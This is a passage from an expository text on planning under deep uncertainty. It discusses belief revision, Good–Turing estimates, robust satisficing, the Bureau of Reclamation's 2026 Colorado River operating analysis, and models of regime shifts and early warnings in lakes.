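Keeping the proportions makes sense for the mine, because a spill has nothing to do with whether the river's flow will shift. It doesn't make sense for the case in the last column, where the engineers discover a second possible cause of a shift. Suppose they had put Shifted at 5 per cent because the only cause they could think of was a lasting change in rainfall. They then realise that the ground could dry out and soak up rain that used to reach the river, as happened near Perth, and they give this a 10 per cent chance of causing a shift, independently of the first cause. The chance that neither happens is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent,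 so Shifted rises to 14.5 per cent. Same is now only about four times as likely as Shifted.

A city that kept the old proportions would wrongly leave Shifted at 5 per cent, and could choose the wrong reservoir as a result. If the second cause had a 15 per cent chance, Shifted would rise to about 19 per cent, just above the level at which Expandable replaces Keep. Discoveries about regime shifts will often be like this one, because an unforeseen cause often leads to a state already on the list.

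Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that keeping the proportions is therefore not a general requirement of rationality. Others have tried to repair the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper (2025) shows that people who have even slight doubts about their original probabilities may drop them when they become aware of something new, and so appear to break the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two stages, in which people first revise their picture of what is possible and then extend their probabilities to it. For the city, most of the work would be in the first stage, because the engineers have to decide what the dry ground means for each column, and they can only do that using hydrology.

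Binmore suggests a more cautious approach, in which the old probabilities only set limits on the new one. Suppose a spill could happen in any of the three states but would do harm only when the river is low, in Drier or Shifted. The probability of a harmful spill is then between zero and 30 per cent, the total for those two states. Binmore would evaluate plans using an average of the two limits, which is 15 per cent if they are weighted equally. That figure at least comes from a stated procedure, but it uses no facts about mines.

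### Expecting to be surprised

These rules apply after a discovery, but the city has to build before it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that people can still take future discoveries into account. They count a person as aware of a possibility if that person could include it in the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware of global warming because the science was beyond them, and so is someone who forgets about health when choosing a career. The city's mine is probably closer to the second case, since somebody knows about it, but not the people who drew up the table.

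Nobody can predict what they will become aware of, but people do learn which situations tend to produce surprises. Steele and Stefánsson argue that expecting surprises in this way fits into the Bayesian framework with only modest changes. Their example is reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, where even supporters admit that scientists today can't predict all the consequences. The city might expect more surprises from storing water in untested rock than from a conventional dam.

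Planners who expect a surprise still don't know whether it will be good or bad. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to destroy an invasive cactus, and it worked, but some other species they introduced to control pests turned out badly. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when coal seemed a workable alternative, and decades later the choice proved to have a climate benefit that the people who made it had not considered. So the city can't rate an option lower just because it is less familiar. It has a better reason to pay for the ability to respond, which is useful whether the surprise is good or bad.

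### Counting kinds that appeared once

Past surprises are the natural evidence for how often to expect new ones. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to use them during their wartime codebreaking. Suppose the city collects records of 100 emergencies at water utilities and sorts them by cause. Most causes appear many times, but five appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next emergency will have a cause not yet in the records is

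(number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations) = 5 ÷ 100 = 5 per cent.

This works because we can treat each of the 100 emergencies in turn as the newest and check whether its cause appears among the other 99. The cause is missing only if it is one of the five that appeared once, so five of the 100 emergencies would have been a surprise. The method needs no list of the unseen kinds and no guess about how many there are.

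The estimate requires all the emergencies to come from the same unchanging process. Suppose that after a regime shift, half of all emergencies have causes nobody has seen before. The old records still give 5 per cent. If five of the next ten emergencies have new causes, each different, the estimate rises only to 10 ÷ 110, or 9 per cent, because the 100 older emergencies outweigh the ten recent ones.

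The estimate also depends on how the city sorts the records. If the city treats every emergency as its own kind because no two are exactly alike, the estimate is 100 per cent, and if it groups them all as "supply failure", the estimate is zero. The estimate also covers only how often new kinds appear, not how serious they are, so a burst valve of an unfamiliar type and a poisoned river each count once.

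### Preparing for no particular future

The city still has to supply water when events fall outside its uncertainty set, so engineers add protection that doesn't depend on knowing what will go wrong. For *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, Gutfraind (2023) interviewed specialists in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering and found that both relied on layered defences, robust design and resilience. A wider search found more than 110 strategies that at least two fields share. They include designing some parts to break so that more important ones survive, and requiring an experienced colleague to check every new operator.

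The city could use six general measures of this kind. Each has a cost, and each fails against some surprises.

| Measure | What it costs the city | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare capacity, such as extra stored water | Money tied up in storage that sits idle in most years | Pollution of the whole reservoir |
| Modular design, with several small treatment works that staff can isolate | The savings from building one large works | Failure of something they share, such as control software |
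| Diversity of sources, such as wells as well as the river | Upkeep and trained staff for the more expensive source | A drought or power cut that affects both |
| Reversibility, such as leasing pumps instead of buying them | Higher yearly payments | Harm that is done before the city can change course |
| Drills | Staff time and interruptions to normal work | An emergency unlike the one people practised |
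| General resilience, such as cash reserves and agreements with neighbouring towns | Other uses of the money | A crisis that affects the neighbours too |

A hidden connection between sources can easily undo the benefit of diversity. If two sources each fail in one year out of ten, for unrelated reasons, they fail together once in a hundred years. If a regional power cut also disables both once in fifty years, they fail together about three times as often. An engineer who hasn't thought of the power cut will overestimate the protection, so even a general measure like diversity depends partly on someone's list of what could go wrong.

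The measures can also work against each other. A reservoir kept full for droughts has less room to hold back a flood. Links between towns let them share water but can also spread contamination. More spending doesn't remove these conflicts, so the city can't protect itself against everything.

Gutfraind considers such strategies effective even against unknown unknowns, partly because they need no precise forecasts. The catalogue is evidence that many professions use them, which is some reason to think they work, but it doesn't compare their results or costs. Gutfraind suggests choosing among them with a grid that has undesirable events in the rows and protective measures in the columns. The grid is a sensible way to find gaps, but it can include only events that somebody has thought of.

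### What the spending implies

Bayesians reply that the city still relies on probabilities when it buys resilience, because the amount it buys reflects a view of how likely surprises are and how bad they could be. Karni and Vierø build their model on a similar idea, that people's choices reveal their expectations of discovering the unknown.

Suppose an emergency pipe to a neighbouring town costs 6 million and would save 60 million in a surprise that made the river unusable. A city that buys it to reduce its expected costs is acting as if the chance of such a surprise were at least 10 per cent, so spending on resilience does involve some judgement about likelihood. But the purchase isn't enough to infer a probability distribution. It is equally consistent with a 1 per cent chance of saving 600 million, and it doesn't identify any particular future state.

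The Bayesian calculation is still useful, especially if the city first counts the benefits it can foresee. Suppose the pipe would be worth 4 million for ordinary bursts and dry summers. To cover the other 2 million of its cost, it would need a one-in-thirty chance of saving 60 million in some unlisted danger. People who could never agree on that probability might still agree that it is higher than one in thirty. If the foreseeable benefits came to 6 million, they would cover the cost and nobody would need to estimate the probability.

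Some comparisons don't need a probability either. If stored treatment equipment would save as much as the pipe in exactly the same emergencies, and costs only 3 million, the city should choose the equipment over the pipe however likely those emergencies are. Choosing between the pipe and a cash reserve is harder because they help in different emergencies. The city has to judge which kinds of surprise are more likely, among those it can think of.

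## Whether methods without probabilities avoid them: the Colorado River analysis

Methods described as probability-free may still assume probabilities implicitly. Suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 futures and reports that a plan succeeds in 700. The analyst hasn't assigned a probability to any of them, but 70 per cent is the plan's chance of success if every simulated future is equally likely. Critics therefore argue that counting futures treats the sample as a probability distribution, and that nobody has justified doing so.

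### How the mix of futures changes the winner

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Plan X does very well if the river turns out wetter and badly if it turns out drier, while plan Y performs more evenly across the two. The table gives the share of futures in which each plan passes and its overall score in two samples.

| Plan | Wetter futures | Drier futures | Score if half are wetter | Score if three quarters are wetter |
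| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 90% | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 55% | 57.5% |

Y wins in the even sample and X wins in the other, although neither plan has changed. If w is the share of wetter futures, the scores are equal when

90w + 10(1 − w) = 60w + 50(1 − w),

which gives w = 4/7, or about 57 per cent. An analyst who uses the even sample and picks the higher score makes the same choice as a Bayesian who puts the chance of a wetter river at 50 per cent. But the Bayesian would have to defend that figure, and the analyst may have split the sample evenly only because it was simple to program. Running ten times as many futures in the same proportions doesn't help, because it only makes the same scores more precise.

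The mix of futures can change the ranking of two plans only if each passes in some future where the other fails. If a third plan passed in every future where X or Y passes, and in some others too, it would not rank behind either of them under any mix. But the score of any plan that passes in some futures and fails in others still depends on the mix.

### A committee of distributions

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this charge against *robust satisficing*, the rule of choosing the plan that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. They focus on the version that Lempert and colleagues recommend with Robust Decision Making.

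Mogensen and Thorstad treat the distributions that the evidence allows as members of a committee. Maxmin expected utility lets the most pessimistic member decide, however many others disagree. Another rule permits any plan that at least one member considers best, which also gives a single member too much power. Robust satisficing seems fairer because it counts how many members find each plan good enough.

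A planner can't simply count how many distributions favour a plan, because a range such as 1 to 30 per cent contains infinitely many. The planner needs some way to measure what share of them favours the plan, and a measure of this kind looks very much like a probability distribution over the distributions. The method was supposed to work without an overall probability, but Savage had already pointed out that such weights combine into one, as the city's equal weights on 1 and 30 per cent did.

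The rule's history supports the critics. Lempert has said it was inspired by Martin Starr's 1966 proposal to give equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and choose the plan that is best under the largest share of them. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a measure of robustness that counts acceptable outcomes. They noted that it gives the same answer as treating all outcomes as equally likely, with acceptable ones valued at 1 and the rest at 0.

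Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply, though they aren't sure how many people it will persuade. Probabilities apply to a list of alternatives of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is too thin to support any single distribution, no member of the committee is the correct one. The share of members who approve of a plan is then not a probability, just as a party's share of seats in parliament isn't the probability that its policies are right.

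This reply works only for someone who thinks no correct distribution exists. Supporters of Robust Decision Making often write that the probabilities are *unknown*, which suggests that a correct distribution exists but they can't find it. The reply also fails for planners who count futures instead of distributions, as most do, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge "harder to evade" in that case.

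A planner could still say that the score only measures how widely a plan works and implies nothing about likelihood. But the planner then needs another reason to prefer the plan with the higher score. Success in more of the simulated futures is a weak reason unless the sample bears some relation to what could happen.

### Why good enough might beat best

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a committee should count plans that are good enough rather than plans that are best, and they draw their answer from voting. Suppose 60 per cent of members prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone. If each member votes for one favourite, the combined policy wins. But if someone splits it into two versions with different subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax alone wins. Under *approval voting*,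 in which members vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the split has little effect on the result.

This protection requires a fixed standard. If "acceptable" means having low regret, a new option can change which of the existing ones pass, much as the offer of a desalination plant changed the city's choice under minimax regret. With a fixed limit of 60 million, the offer does not change which reservoirs pass in which states. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret-based standard that Lempert and colleagues usually use. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If the Earth became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but nobody would call the result acceptable.

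These are good reasons to prefer a fixed standard to regret, and approval voting to voting for a single favourite. They support satisficing itself less strongly, because Mogensen and Thorstad accept that another voting method, with no standard of acceptability, might be better still. The policies also play out over decades, so nobody has yet seen whether planners who satisfice get better results.

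### The Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the main dams on the Colorado River, has used this method for a real decision. According to the Bureau's *Purpose and Need* (2026), the river supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Its main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. The operating rules for both expire in 2026. The Bureau published a draft analysis of possible replacements in January 2026 and the final version in July.

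Each alternative is a set of rules for how much water to release from Powell and how far to cut deliveries from Mead when the reservoirs are low. The cuts fall on the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada, and the Bureau also makes assumptions about cuts to Mexico. Large cuts protect the reservoirs but hurt farms and cities.

For many years the Bureau of Reclamation simulated each set of rules with many possible sequences of river flow, called *traces*. It reported the risk as the share of traces in which a reservoir fell too low. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of the draft, explains why the Bureau stopped doing this. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.) Risk percentages can be highly sensitive to the choice of traces, and scientists don't agree on how likely different flows are. Planners will have overlooked serious dangers if the river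 turns out drier than the traces, or imposed unnecessary cuts if it turns out wetter.

In the executive summary of the final version of *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation concludes that its own earlier risk projections failed to convey the real danger and contributed to poor protection against the present drought. It has invested in better predictions since 2004, with only limited improvement.

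### How the Bureau chose its futures

The draft analysis uses 400 traces from five collections, or *ensembles*, which the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes.

| Ensemble | Source of the flows | Traces used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stress Test | The river's record from 1988 to 2023 | 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Climate models and a model of runoff | 64 |
| Drying with Variability | Past flows with a long-term decline and larger swings | 100 |
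| Paleo Drought Resampled | A reconstruction of the drought of 1576 to 1600 | 50 of 100 |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Older climate projections with wet and dry spells in a reconstructed order | 150 of 5,600 |

Several of these ensembles reflect the possibility that the river has already changed. The Stress Test starts in 1988 because studies found that the basin's temperature trend shifted in the late 1980s, after which the same rain and snow produced less flow. Average flow over those years is 11 per cent below the average for the record since 1906.

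The Bureau used every trace from the first three ensembles and selected from the other two for variety. It described each trace with 13 statistics, such as its driest single year and its wettest ten years. It then repeatedly added the trace that differed most from those already in the set, until the set was full. This procedure, the *Kennard–Stone algorithm*, leaves few gaps in the range of conditions, which helps planners find where a plan fails.

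It also means the sample is not a forecast, even of what the climate models project. Suppose an ensemble has 90 similar traces and 10 unusual ones. A random sample of 20 would contain about two of the unusual traces, but a sample chosen for variety could contain all ten. That is fine for exploration, but if an analyst then counts passes and gives each trace equal weight, the unusual ones have five times the influence that their share of the ensemble would justify.

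Before sampling the last ensemble, the Bureau removed 996 of its 5,600 traces for being too wet. It discarded any trace whose wettest year, wettest two or five years, or 30-year average exceeded a set limit. It considered such high flows dubious and wanted to avoid "shifting" the final set towards wetter conditions.

Planners can drop an implausible future if they judge it hardly possible, without giving it a precise probability. But the concern about shifting the set is about proportions, which matter only if someone will count the futures. The sampling rule made removing very wet traces more important, because it favoured variety and would have tended to select the most extreme traces. The Bureau describes no equivalent filter for very dry traces. Some very wet traces remain in the sample, mostly from the CMIP5-LOCA ensemble, which the Bureau used in full.

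The resulting sample contains a lot of drought. In at least half of the 400 traces, the driest ten years are drier than any ten years between 1906 and 2024. Including this much drought may be sensible for a river that scientists expect to get drier, but it is still a judgement about the future.

### Scores and failure thresholds

For the draft, the Bureau combined the 400 traces with three sets of starting reservoir levels, giving 1,200 futures for each alternative. An alternative's *robustness score* is the percentage of those futures in which it meets a goal. One goal is to keep Powell's surface above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power and may be unable to release enough water for users downstream, so the goal leaves a small margin.

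The Bureau says this score isn't a risk percentage because it covers a much broader set of conditions and is meant to rank the alternatives, not to predict success. Both points are true, but the score and the risk percentage are calculated the same way, as the share of traces in which a reservoir crosses a line. Even the Bureau treats the score as a likelihood in a table in the final version, where it writes that a higher score means Powell is "more likely" to stay above the 3,490 feet needed to generate power. That is true only if the mix of futures is a reasonable guide to their likelihood.

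The Bureau also looked for the conditions in which each alternative fails, applying a version of the Patient Rule Induction Method to one streamflow statistic at a time. For each statistic, it found the value above which at least 90 per cent of futures met the goal, or below which they did when the danger was too much water. It then picked the statistic that best identified the failures.

The draft illustrates this with an alternative called Supply Driven, which sets Powell's releases mainly at 65 per cent of the river's average natural flow over the past three years. Natural flow is the Bureau's estimate of what the river would carry past Lees Ferry, just below Powell, without dams and diversions. Under this alternative, Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if natural flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought (a million acre-feet is about 1.2 billion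 cubic metres). The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so the alternative would probably not keep Powell above 3,500 feet if that drought happened again.

This finding is much more useful than a score. Whether Powell falls too low in one simulated drought depends on the model, the rules and the starting level, not on how many other droughts the analyst simulated. People who disagree about the chance of such a drought can therefore still agree on what it would do. They must decide whether the drought is likely enough to matter, as with a break-even probability, but this is a narrower task than assigning a probability to every possible flow.

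The threshold isn't entirely independent of the sample, though, because the Bureau applies its 90 per cent rule to the same 1,200 futures. Suppose a plan has these results:

| Average flow (million acre-feet a year) | Futures | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 13 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 to 13 | 40 | 30 |
| 11 to 12 | 40 | 20 |

If the analyst considers only whole-number thresholds, the plan passes in 130 of the 140 futures above 12, or 93 per cent. It passes in 150 of the 180 futures above 11, or 83 per cent, which is too low, so the threshold is 12. If the analyst then adds 200 very wet futures and the plan passes in all of them, it passes in 350 of the 380 futures above 11, or 92 per cent, and the threshold falls to 11. The plan now appears to withstand a drier river, although its results between 11 and 13 have not changed.

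Leaving out very wet traces therefore tends to raise the drought thresholds as well as lower the scores. The effect on a threshold is limited, because a future can move the threshold only by changing how accurately it predicts whether the plan passes or fails. If a plan always passes above some flow and always fails below it, adding wet futures barely moves the threshold but can raise the score to almost 100 per cent.

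### The final version

The final version adds a sixth alternative, which the Bureau prefers, and changes how it reports the thresholds. The table gives the results for Powell. The largest cut is the most that each set of rules would normally take from the Lower Basin and Mexico in a year. The score covers 2027 to 2039. The threshold is an average natural flow for 2027 to 2036, and if the actual average is at or below it, Powell would probably fall under 3,500 feet at least once in that decade. Cuts and flows are in millions of acre-feet.

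| Alternative | Largest cut | Score | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 8.1 |

Supply Driven's threshold has risen from 11.9 in the draft to 12.5, but the two figures cover different periods, so the increase doesn't show that the alternative has become more fragile. The draft's figure was for the driest ten years in a trace, whenever they came, and the new one is for the decade from 2027. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, ten-year averages of 12.5 or lower have occurred seven times since 2000, so these rules would still probably fail in conditions that have already occurred on the river.

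The top three alternatives rank in the same order by score and by threshold. Maximum Operational Flexibility withstands the driest decade and has the highest score, followed by Enhanced Coordination and then the Preferred alternative. Their thresholds are far enough apart that a different mix of wet and dry futures probably wouldn't reorder them, but it could easily change the gap between scores of 58 and 94 per cent. In a sample with no severe droughts, all three might score close to 100.

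The two measures rank Basic Coordination and Supply Driven differently. Supply Driven has the higher score, but Basic Coordination withstands a slightly drier decade. The three extra years in the score may explain some of this difference. But the two alternatives may also fail in different futures, like plans X and Y, and then their ranking would depend on the mix of futures.

Mead may be another case. The scores for keeping it above 975 feet in every month are 77 per cent for Maximum Operational Flexibility, 74 for Enhanced Coordination and 72 for the Preferred alternative. But when the decade's flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Mead is below 975 feet least often under the Preferred alternative (49 per cent of months, against 56 under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 59 under Enhanced Coordination). A sample with more futures this dry might therefore put the Preferred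 alternative ahead. The evidence is mixed, though, because the Preferred alternative ranks behind the other two on Mead's median level in very dry futures. In any case, a difference of a few points in the score is not a good enough reason to choose between the three.

The Bureau of Reclamation published five sensitivity analyses with the final version, on subjects such as Upper Basin water demand and deliveries to Mexico. None is about the mix of traces. Recalculating the scores with different weights on wet and dry futures would show which rankings readers can rely on, and would need no new simulations.

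The Bureau partly remedies this by reporting some results separately for groups of futures. It sorts the drier futures into four groups by average flow from 2027 to 2036: 12 to 13 million acre-feet a year, 11 to 12, 10 to 11, and below 10. In the driest group, Powell stays above 3,500 feet in 87 per cent of months under Maximum Operational Flexibility, 72 per cent under Enhanced Coordination and 62 per cent under the Preferred alternative, but only 35 per cent under Supply Driven and 20 per cent under Basic Coordination. These figures don't depend on how many futures are in the other groups, so readers can apply their own weights. The mix within each group still matters, but much less than the mix of the whole sample.

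### Two readings of the same plan

The Bureau calls the Preferred alternative "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable in the next 10 years". It reasons that the river has never had a decade as dry as the thresholds of 10.1 for Powell and 10.0 for Mead, which are about 15 per cent below the driest decade on record. But in the Bureau's simulations of the same alternative, Powell falls below 3,500 feet at some point between 2027 and 2039 in 42 per cent of futures.

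These statements don't strictly contradict each other. The score covers three more years, and one bad month is enough to fail. A few dry years early on could also drain a low reservoir even if the decade's average turned out fine. But they leave very different impressions of whether Powell is safe, and a reader has to make a judgement about likelihood to decide which to believe. The 42 per cent is credible only if the mix of futures is roughly representative, and "reasonably unlikely" only if the historical record is a guide to the next decade.

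The second judgement is risky for a river that may be going through a regime shift. The Bureau itself expects the ten years from 2017 to 2026 to average about 11.5 million acre-feet, which would replace 2012 to 2021 as the driest ten on record. If that happens, a planner who had treated 11.8 million acre-feet as the lower limit would have been wrong within five years.

The Bureau has avoided assigning a probability to each future, and it uses that freedom well in its thresholds. But it still made judgements about likelihood when it chose the ensembles, removed the wet traces and compared the thresholds with history. The advantage over the old risk percentages is that the Bureau has published enough detail for outsiders to find and dispute most of these judgements.

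### The decision

The public sent 18,127 submissions on the draft, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, though most were form letters. The Grand Canyon Trust (2026), a conservation group, pointed out that natural flow averaged 10.8 million acre-feet a year from 2020 to 2025, and 9.5 million from 2000 to 2004. These averages can't be compared with the ten-year thresholds, because short droughts are often more intense than long ones. But they show how dry the river can be for five or six years, which matters more when the reservoirs have little water left to cover the shortfall. The group blamed the low reservoirs on the failure to cut water use in line with the river's decline.

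The seven states never agreed on long-term rules. On 21 August 2026 the Department of the Interior, the Bureau's parent department, issued its Record of Decision, which adopts the Preferred alternative, a framework for setting the rules from 2027 to 2036, normally two years at a time. The department issued the first set, for 2027 and 2028, on the same day. The rules must keep cuts to the Lower Basin to at most 3 million acre-feet a year and yearly releases from Powell between 5 and 12 million acre-feet. If Powell is forecast to fall below 3,500 feet or Mead below 1,000, the government must consult on further action.

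The framework resembles the plans with signposts and triggers that London and the Netherlands use, and it takes effect with very little water in reserve. The snowpack in 2026 was the lowest since records began in the 1930s, and in the spring the government took emergency measures to protect Glen Canyon Dam. The Bureau of Reclamation estimated that Powell and Mead together held about 12.5 million acre-feet by the end of July, the least since before Powell began to fill in 1963. The Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) estimates the year's inflow to Powell at only 3.5 million acre-feet, not counting the effect of reservoirs upstream.

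Low storage affects the thresholds too. A reservoir that starts with less water fails at a higher flow, so the figure of 10.1 applies only if the starting levels in the simulations were about right. The figure also depends on the rules the Bureau modeled. The real rules will change every two years or so, so the Bureau had to model one plausible version of them for the whole decade. If later rules cut deliveries less than that version does, Powell could fall below 3,500 feet even in a decade with flows above the threshold.

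## Whether regime shifts can be foreseen or given a probability

Lake Powell's safety depends partly on whether the Colorado River has permanently shifted to lower flows. A Bayesian planner needs a probability for such a shift, and a planner who relies on signposts and triggers needs to notice it in time. A model of how a shift happens helps show when planners can estimate its probability or notice it early enough.

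### A lake with two states

In 1999 Stephen Carpenter, Donald Ludwig and William Brock published a model of phosphorus, the nutrient that feeds algae, in a lake. The amount of phosphorus P changes at the rate

dP/dt = L − sP + rP^q/(m^q + P^q).

L is the load, the phosphorus that farms and sewage add each year. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate s, through its outflow and into the mud. The last term is the phosphorus that the mud releases back into the water. It is small while the lake is clear, rises steeply as P approaches m, and levels off at r. The exponent q determines how steep the rise is.

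In an invented lake, s = 0.55 per year, r = 100 tonnes per year, m = 100 tonnes and q = 2. Setting dP/dt to zero gives the amounts of phosphorus, in tonnes, at which gains and losses balance.

| Load (tonnes a year) | Clear state | Threshold | Murky state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9 | None | None |
| 5 | 11 | 79 | 100 |
| 7 | 19 | 55 | 120 |
| 8 | 26 | 44 | 126 |
| 9 | None | None | 132 |

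For loads between about 4.7 and 8.3 tonnes, the lake has two stable states with a threshold between them. At a load of 7 tonnes, a lake that starts with 50 tonnes of phosphorus falls to 19, and one that starts with 60 rises to 120.

Suppose farmers slowly raise the load from 7 tonnes to 9. The clear state disappears at 8.3, and the lake eventually settles at 132 tonnes of phosphorus. Lowering the load back to 7 tonnes leaves the lake murky, because the mud releases more than eight times as much phosphorus as the farms add. The load has to fall below 4.7 tonnes before the lake clears. A cut of 0.7 tonnes from the load of 9 would have prevented the shift, but reversing it takes a cut of 4.3 tonnes. If s were below 0.5, the lake would stay murky even with no load.

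Researchers can fit such models to real lakes. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) calibrates a phosphorus model to Lake Bourget in France, which received about 300 tonnes of phosphorus in 1974. But it is unclear how many lakes have two stable states. *Network resilience* (2020) calls the question highly controversial, and *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis of ecological data in which threshold responses were rarely detectable.

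### Slow change, noise and speed

The farmers tipped the lake through slow change, but noise, such as a storm, could have tipped it sooner. At a load of 7 tonnes, a storm that washes in 40 tonnes of phosphorus raises the amount in the lake from 19 tonnes to 59, past the threshold of 55. At a load of 5 tonnes, the lake would recover from the same storm, because the threshold is 68 tonnes above the clear state.

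A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. A waiter can walk across a room with a full glass but will spill it by running, even though the glass could stand safely anywhere in the room. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of early warnings, calls this rate-induced tipping. The invented lake can't tip this way, because its clear state at any load is below the threshold at every other load. The Atlantic's circulation might tip this way. *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse* (SciTechDaily, 2026), a release from Utrecht University, reports that its collapse may depend on how fast the Earth warms rather than on a fixed temperature limit.

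A warning is most likely when slow change causes the shift, because the system itself changes as it approaches the tipping point. If a rare storm causes the shift, forecasters can at most estimate the probability of such a storm in a given period. To foresee rate-induced tipping, they need to know how conditions will change.

A slow response can also give managers time to act. When the load reaches 9 tonnes, the invented lake's phosphorus rises by only about 0.7 tonnes a year as it passes 34 tonnes, the highest level the clear state can have. If the farmers cut the load back to 7 tonnes before the phosphorus reaches 55 tonnes, the lake clears again. Du Plessis and colleagues call this a safe overshoot.

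### Shifts that have happened before

If a system has switched back and forth in the past, planners can estimate the odds of another switch from its record. The standard method is the *Markov-switching model*, which the economist James Hamilton applied to American economic growth in 1989. He assumed that the economy is in one of two regimes, which nobody observes directly, and that it has a fixed chance of moving between them in each period. The method estimates those chances from the data, along with the probability that the economy is in each regime at any time.

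Suppose tree rings show that the invented city's river spent 150 of the past 210 years in a wet regime and 60 in a dry one, with three switches in each direction. The yearly chance of leaving the wet regime is then about 3 ÷ 150, or 2 per cent. For a river that is wet now, the chance of at least one switch within thirty years is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45 per cent.

The city can also update its view of which regime the river is in. If the city was certain last year that the regime was wet, it starts this year with a 2 per cent chance that the regime is dry. If restrictions are ten times as likely in the dry regime as in the wet one, a year with restrictions raises that chance to 17 per cent.

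These probabilities come from evidence of actual shifts, which the city's hundred-year record lacked. But just three switches are consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from 0.4 to 5.8 per cent, and so with a thirty-year chance from 11 to 83 per cent. If the city treats such a switch as its Shifted column, Keep, Expandable or Large could have the lowest expected cost, depending on where in that range the thirty-year chance lies. The model also gives no probability to a third regime that the river has never entered.

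### Thresholds that nobody has crossed

For a shift with no precedent, economists often use a *hazard rate*, the chance that the shift happens in the next period if it hasn't happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of a shift within t years is 1 − exp(−ht). *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* combines published models of eight climate tipping points. In some of these models, the chance of tipping in each period rises with temperature.

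The hazard rate has to be based on a view of where the threshold might be. Suppose scientists think the invented lake's tipping load is between 7 and 12 tonnes, with every value equally likely, and the load is now 7. Raising it to 8 has a one-in-five chance of tipping the lake. If the lake is still clear after it has had time to respond, the threshold must be above 8, so staying at 8 is safe. But a model whose hazard rate depends only on the current load implies a new risk every year at 8 tonnes. That makes sense if the danger is a storm, but not if it is a fixed threshold already known to be above 8.

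A higher probability of a shift isn't always a reason for caution. Stephen Polasky, Aart de Zeeuw and Florian Wagener showed this in 2011 with a simple model of a manager who harvests a resource that regrows, such as fish. The table shows how a possible shift affects the best policy.

| Effect of the shift | Manager can't influence its chance | Its chance depends on the stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
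| The stock collapses | Harvest more | Could go either way |
| The stock grows differently from then on | No change | Harvest less |

If a disease might kill all the fish whatever the manager does, leaving them in the sea becomes less worthwhile. A hazard rate of 3 per cent then has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the interest rate. If a larger stock makes the collapse less likely, the manager also has a reason to harvest less, which may be stronger or weaker than the reason to harvest more. Caution is most clearly justified when the manager can make the shift less likely and the stock would survive it in a changed state.

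The invented city can't influence whether its river shifts, so it has no reason for that kind of caution. Its reason to build a bigger reservoir is that water shortages after a shift would be very expensive.

### Slowing down before a shift

Some researchers try to tell from a particular system's fluctuations whether it is close to tipping, which hazard rates don't show. As a system approaches a tipping point through slow change, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called *critical slowing down*.

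If λ is the recovery rate, a small disturbance shrinks by a factor of exp(−λΔt) over a time Δt. When random disturbances keep arriving, this factor is also the correlation between readings taken Δt apart:

autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt).

It rises towards 1 as λ falls towards zero. The variance rises too, in proportion to 1/λ, because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive. The table shows this for the clear state of the invented lake, with one reading a year.

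| Load (tonnes a year) | Recovery rate λ (per year) | Years to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance (relative to a load of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.327 | 2.1 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.193 | 3.6 | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.089 | 7.8 | 0.91 | 3.7 |
| 8.2 | 0.055 | 12.6 | 0.95 | 6.0 |

Such changes are hard to detect in real data. With fifty readings at each load, the difference between two estimates of autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.13, so a rise from 0.72 to 0.82 could easily be due to chance. A rise to 0.95 would be about twice that standard error, but by then the load is within 2 per cent of the tipping point.

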